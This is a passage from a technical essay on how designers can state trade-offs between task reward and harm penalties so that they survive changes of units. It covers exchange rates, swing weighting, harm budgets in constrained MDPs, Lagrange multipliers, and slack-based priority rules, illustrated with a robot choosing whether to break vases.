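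The threshold needs a fixed zero, which the Bradley–Terry model does not provide. Suppose two answers have harmlessness scores of 1 and −1. The transformation changes these to 0.69 and −2, a difference of 2.69. Another reward model could fit the same human choices equally well with scores of 4 and 2, but these become 1.61 and 1.10, a difference of 0.51. A language model trained with the first reward model would give up about five times as much helpfulness to avoid the more harmful answer as one trained with the second.

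## How can a trade-off be stated so that it survives a change of units?

A penalty coefficient of 5 expresses a designer's decision about harm only until someone changes the task reward or the measure of harm. The designer could instead state the decision without mentioning rewards, for example, that the robot may take up to ten minutes longer to avoid breaking one vase. An engineer who later changes the reward function can work out a new coefficient from that sentence. A designer can also set a limit on harm, or on how much of the task the agent may give up to prevent harm.

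### An exchange rate between named outcomes

To turn the sentence about the vase into a coefficient, the designer looks up the values that the current functions give to both outcomes. Write ΔR for the task reward lost through a ten-minute delay and ΔH for the harm of one broken vase. The robot should be indifferent between the two, so

λ = ΔR / ΔH.

If the robot loses 1 point per minute and a broken vase counts as 2 units of harm, λ is 10/2 = 5. The table shows what happens when the designer multiplies the task reward by 10 and the robot can save a vase by taking an eight-minute detour.

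| | Original rewards, λ = 5 | Task reward × 10, λ = 5 | Task reward × 10, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward lost by the detour | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| Penalty for breaking the vase | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Robot's choice | Detour | Breaks the vase | Detour |

With the old coefficient, the robot would accept a delay of only one minute to save a vase. The recomputed coefficient, 100/2 = 50, restores the ten-minute limit.

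This works for any change of units. Suppose someone replaces R by cR + b and H by kH + m, where c and k are positive and the constants enter each episode's total once. The constants cancel from ΔR and ΔH, so the recomputed coefficient is (c/k)λ. The new objective is

cR + b − (c/k)λ(kH + m) = c(R − λH) + b − (c/k)λm,

which is a positive affine transformation of the old one, so the optimal policies stay the same. Proposition 1(b) of Turner and colleagues corrects λ in the same way when R changes, but the designer has to know c. With an exchange rate, the designer only has to evaluate the named outcomes again.

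A caring weight can also come from an exchange rate. In Craft World, a designer might decide that the acting agent should take up to 20 extra steps to save the second agent from being stranded. Twenty steps lower the acting agent's reward by 20, and returning the key raises the second agent's reward by 90, so α₂ is 20/90, or about 0.22. If the designer multiplies the acting agent's rewards by 10, α₂ becomes about 2.2, and the agent still returns the key. The designer still had to make an interpersonal comparison, but it was between 20 steps and a stranded agent, which other people can understand and dispute.

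Once λ is fixed, the two functions determine every other exchange rate. If losing a parcel reduces the robot's reward by 50 points, λ = 5 means that it will abandon a parcel to save more than five vases. If H assigns 40 units to a person's broken arm, the robot will accept a delay of up to 200 minutes to avoid breaking one, but will break the arm if avoiding it would take longer. A designer who finds this unacceptable could give injuries a separate coefficient, or decide that no amount of saved time justifies them.

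### Swing weighting

Decision analysts, who help organisations with several objectives choose between options, have studied how to obtain such rates from people. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to make up for a loss on another.

A common way to find these trade-offs is swing weighting, which the UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) explains for civil servants. On each criterion, the best option scores 100, the worst scores 0 and the rest fall in between. A point on one criterion may not be worth the same as a point on another, so participants also weight the criteria. They find the criterion where the difference, or swing, between the worst and best options matters most, and give it a weight of 100. A swing that matters half as much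 gets 50. They then multiply each option's scores by the weights and add up the results.

Under the guidance, importance alone must not determine the weights. Safety is very important in a family car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them.

Suppose our robot can cause delays of 0 to 20 minutes and can break at most one vase. If the designer gives the swing in delay a weight of 100 and the swing in harm a weight of 50, one vase is worth ten minutes. Now the robot moves to a room with two vases. The swing in harm is twice as large, so its weight must rise to 100 to keep the rate at ten minutes per vase. If the designer leaves it at 50, both vases together are worth ten minutes, so the robot will accept only a five-minute delay to save one.

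A fixed weight on range-normalised rewards causes the same error. In the earlier example, the very harmful option E made the range of harm ten times larger, so the weight should have risen from 0.3 to 3.

### Stated weights respond too little to the range

When the range of outcomes changes, people often adjust their weights less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the range in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found this under both methods they tested.

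Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people to weigh salary against vacation. As Baron (2000) describes the task in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, people considered jobs with starting salaries between $25,000 and $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. The second range of vacation days is twice as wide, so its weight relative to salary should double. When people rated importance, the weight did not increase. Suppose someone says in both cases that the salary range matters twice as much as the vacation range. If value rises evenly with dollars and days, that person values a day of vacation at $500 in the first case and $250 in the second.

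Fischer got better results with swing weights and with direct trade-offs, in which people changed one range until it mattered as much as the other. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the figures on an index where 0 means no adjustment to the range and 1 means full adjustment. Importance ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and direct trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found that swing weights and trade-offs were significantly more sensitive to the range than direct ratings.

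Even an index of 0.62 can lead to a bad choice. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest is worst or joint worst on everything else, but it wins if the buyer stretches each criterion to a scale of 0 to 10 and keeps those weights. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. (The totals are arithmetic on Monat's scores and weights.)

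Monat's solution is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, for instance at $4,000 and $6,000 for a television, whatever the televisions on offer cost. This suits an artificial agent, because giving it new options doesn't move the ends of the scale. Swing weights can be used on such a scale if people judge the swing between its fixed ends, because that is the interval the weight applies to. Monat doubts that they belong there because they might correct for the range twice, but judging the swing this way avoids that.

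Asking for an exchange rate directly doesn't remove every inconsistency. Baron cites a survey in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced their risk of injury three times as much. If a designer accepted a ten-minute delay to save one vase but only 12 minutes to save three, λ would be 5 from the first answer and 2 from the second. In Baron's own experiment, people valued an hour of travel at about $16 when buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when buying a $270 television. A designer might similarly allow a longer detour on a two-hour job than on a ten-minute one, although the vase and the lost minutes are the same.

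Baron favours showing people where their answers are inconsistent and asking them to resolve the conflict. In related work on health, people raised no serious objections to this, and different ways of measuring their values agreed better afterwards. To set λ, the designer could state the trade-off for one vase and for three and, if the answers conflict, decide which to change. If both still seem right, the designer may care less about each additional vase. The harm function should then reflect this, because no single λ can.

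### A harm budget

Instead of pricing harm, a designer can limit it. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use the standard form, a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[H] ≤ d.

Multiplying R by a positive c doesn't change which policies meet the limit, because the limit doesn't include R. It doesn't change how those policies rank either, so the best one stays the same. Even if the designer rewrites R completely, any policy that meets the limit still causes expected harm of at most d.

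The problem does contain a coefficient, but the solution determines it. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a linear programme over how often the agent takes each action in each state. In a linear programme with a solution, the highest reward within the limit equals the lowest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

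g(λ) = max E[R − λ(H − d)],

where the maximum is over all policies. The λ that gives this lowest value, λ*, is the Lagrange multiplier. If the designer multiplies R by c, the function becomes

max E[cR − λ(H − d)] = c · g(λ/c),

which is lowest when λ/c = λ*. The multiplier therefore rises to cλ* by itself, as Proposition 1(b) would require.

Suppose a robot has three ways of working and may break at most four vases per 100 jobs.

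| Plan | Task reward | Vases broken per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 0 |
| Normal | 90 | 2 |
| Fast | 100 | 6 |

The best policy uses the normal plan for half the jobs and the fast plan for the other half, which earns 95 and breaks exactly four vases. Switching from the normal plan to the fast plan earns 10 more and breaks four more vases, so λ* is 2.5. With the task reward multiplied by 10, λ* is 25 and the robot behaves as before.

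The limit d is in units of harm, so rescaling H without rescaling d changes the agent's behaviour. If an engineer starts counting vases per 1,000 jobs but leaves the limit at 4, the robot may break only 0.4 vases per 100 jobs and has to use the slow plan 80% of the time. If the engineer counts per ten jobs instead, a limit of 4 allows 40 broken vases per 100 jobs, so the robot always uses the fast plan. Recording the limit as "four vases per 100 jobs" lets anyone recompute d after a change of units.

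Lindner and colleagues point out that a fixed λ also implies a limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) makes the same observation about agents trained to withstand disturbed sensor readings. At λ = 3, our robot uses the normal plan and breaks two vases, as it would under a limit of two. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 10 and keeps λ at 3, the robot uses the fast plan, and the implied limit rises to six.

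### What a budget leaves out

An agent with a harm limit has no reason to cause less harm than the limit allows. If the fast plan earned only 90.1, the robot would still use it for half the jobs, breaking two extra vases for a gain of 0.05. Belouadah and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, and their method ended with average costs between 23.4 and 24.4. To discourage harm below the limit, the designer could have the agent maximise R − λH subject to the same limit. With λ = 3, our robot would always use the normal plan, but choosing λ again requires an exchange rate between reward and harm.

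A limit on expected harm also does little to limit the worst case. Four vases per 100 jobs is the same average as 4,000 vases in one job out of 100,000.

Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. Belouadah and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies it with room to spare. Ma and colleagues add a safety margin to the predicted cost because their agent's model of the world may be wrong. They note that the margin can be so large that no policy qualifies. When that happens, the designer has to raise the limit, reduce the margin or give up the task.

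Training can cause trouble even when a solution exists. A program usually starts with some λ and adjusts it after each round by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − d)),

where H is the current policy's expected harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose η is 0.05, λ starts at 0 and our robot finds the best plan in every round. It begins with the fast plan, which exceeds the limit by two vases, so λ rises by 0.1 per round and reaches 2.5 after 25 rounds. After that the robot switches to the normal plan, λ falls, the robot returns to the fast plan, and so on. Its average harm is on target, but it keeps going over the limit. If no plan broke fewer than five vases, λ would rise forever and the task would eventually count for almost nothing.

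Multiplying the task reward by 10 makes the robot spend 250 rounds above the limit instead of 25, because λ must reach 25 in steps of the same size. The solution is unchanged, but a robot training in a real building breaks ten times as many vases before reaching it. Multiplying η by 10 as well restores the original schedule.

Belouadah and colleagues try to reduce such delays and swings. When a policy exceeds the limit by g, their method temporarily adds to λ an amount proportional to

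g / ‖∇g‖²,

where ‖∇g‖ measures how strongly the policy's settings affect harm. The correction is therefore gentler where a small adjustment would change harm a lot. By this formula, rescaling H and d together doesn't alter how far the correction moves the policy. Rescaling R does alter its strength relative to the task, because the pull of the task reward grows and the correction doesn't.

On all four navigation tasks, their method achieved the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such correction, ended with costs between 22.0 and 26.8, and IPO, a penalty method, between 27.1 and 34.7. A harm budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained agent stays within it, so the designer still has to measure the harm.

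### Priority rules and an allowed loss

A designer can avoid coefficients by ranking the objectives. If harm comes first, the agent finds the policies with the lowest expected harm and chooses the one with the highest task reward among them. Rescaling either function has no effect, because the rule uses only the order in which each function ranks the policies. But the agent will sacrifice any amount of task reward for the smallest reduction in harm. Our robot would always use the slow plan, and if that plan broke one vase in a million jobs, the robot would do nothing. If the task comes first instead, harm matters only when policies tie on task reward.

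Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, put the task first but allow some loss of task reward. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. The robot finds the best expected task reward, V*, and then minimises side effects among policies that earn at least V* − δ, where δ is called the slack. At each step, the robot may take any action whose value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best available action's value. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a slack of 15, it can lose up to 0.75 per step, and losing that much on every step forever adds up to 15 after discounting.

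They chose this approach partly because the time spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units. Multiplying all the side-effect penalties by the same positive number doesn't change how the policies rank, but the ratios between penalties still matter. In their experiments a severe side effect has a penalty of 10 and a mild one 5, so the agent treats one severe effect as equal to two mild ones.

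The slack is measured in units of task reward. Suppose our robot must choose a single plan and has a slack of 15. It may use the normal plan, which earns 10 less than the fast one, but not the slow plan, which earns 40 less. It therefore uses the normal plan and breaks two vases per 100 jobs. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 10 and leaves the slack at 15, the normal plan earns 100 less than the fast one and is no longer allowed. The robot must then use the fast plan, which breaks six vases per 100 jobs.

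Stating the slack as a fraction of V* solves this problem, but the result then depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. The next table sets the slack at 15% of the best plan's reward.

| Change to the task reward | Slow, normal, fast | Slack | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 90, 100 | 15 | Normal |
| Multiplied by 10 | 600, 900, 1,000 | 150 | Normal |
| 200 added to each total | 260, 290, 300 | 45 | Slow |
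| 50 subtracted from each total | 10, 40, 50 | 7.5 | Fast |

The constants don't change how much better one plan is than another, but they determine whether the robot breaks zero, two or six vases. The designer could prevent this by defining the slack as a fraction of the plan's gain over a named alternative, such as leaving the job undone. A constant that applies to both the plan and the alternative then cancels.

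Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the slack needed to avoid side effects completely. It solves the task once with all actions available and once without the actions that cause side effects, then takes the difference between the two values. For our robot this is 100 − 60 = 40. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 10 and runs the algorithm again, it gives 400, so the robot still chooses the slow plan. If the designer thinks 40 is too much value to give up, they have to choose a smaller slack.

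An agent with a slack will use all of it if that reduces side effects even slightly. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that can give up half its task value and avoid every side effect, or give up only a quarter and accept a penalty of 3. With a slack of one half, it gives up half, even if a penalty of 3 is trivial. They restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, which is sensible because the rule puts the task first.

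### Deriving a weight and checking it

The next table shows which specifications preserve the optimal policy when the designer multiplies the task reward by c or the harm by k.

| What the designer fixes | Task reward × c | Harm × k |
|---|---|---|
| A coefficient, λ | Only if λ is multiplied by c | Only if λ is divided by k |
| An exchange rate, with λ recomputed | Yes | Yes |
| A harm budget, d | Yes | Only if d is multiplied by k |
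| An allowed task loss, δ | Only if δ is multiplied by c | Yes |
| A strict priority | Yes | Yes |

A budget suits a designer who often revises the task reward but can count harm in stable units, such as broken vases. An exchange rate is better when the agent should keep reducing harm even below any set limit, but someone has to keep the rate up to date.

The designer should first choose reference outcomes and describe them in physical terms, such as a ten-minute delay and one broken vase. These outcomes should be similar in size to the ones the agent will face, because a trade-off rate set for one vase may not hold for a hundred. They should also stay the same when the agent gains new options.

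The coefficient is then the task reward lost in one outcome divided by the harm avoided in the other, and the designer must recompute it whenever either function changes. For a language model, the reference outcomes could be two answers to the same prompt, such as the more helpful answer A and the less harmful answer B in the earlier example. A designer who considered them equally good overall would set λ to 2 with the original harm ratings, and to about 0.75 after the harm raters received clearer guidelines. (If training then divides by each group's standard deviation, λ can still cancel.)

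Finally, the designer should test the coefficient on choices whose right answer is known, including some close to the exchange rate. At ten minutes per vase, the robot should take an 8-minute detour to save a vase but not a 12-minute one. If someone multiplies the task reward by 10 and forgets to rescale λ, the robot fails the 8-minute test. It would still pass a test with a 30-second detour, because the unchanged λ still justifies a delay of up to one minute.

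Some tests should involve outcomes that the designer didn't use to derive λ. Suppose someone doubles the reward deducted for each minute but still deducts 50 for a lost parcel. Recomputing λ from the ten-minute delay gives 10, and the robot passes both detour tests. But it now abandons a parcel to save three vases, when before it would have done so only for six or more. The designer can find this error before training by calculating R − λH for each option. Testing the trained agent on the same choices then shows whether it learned the calculated trade-off.
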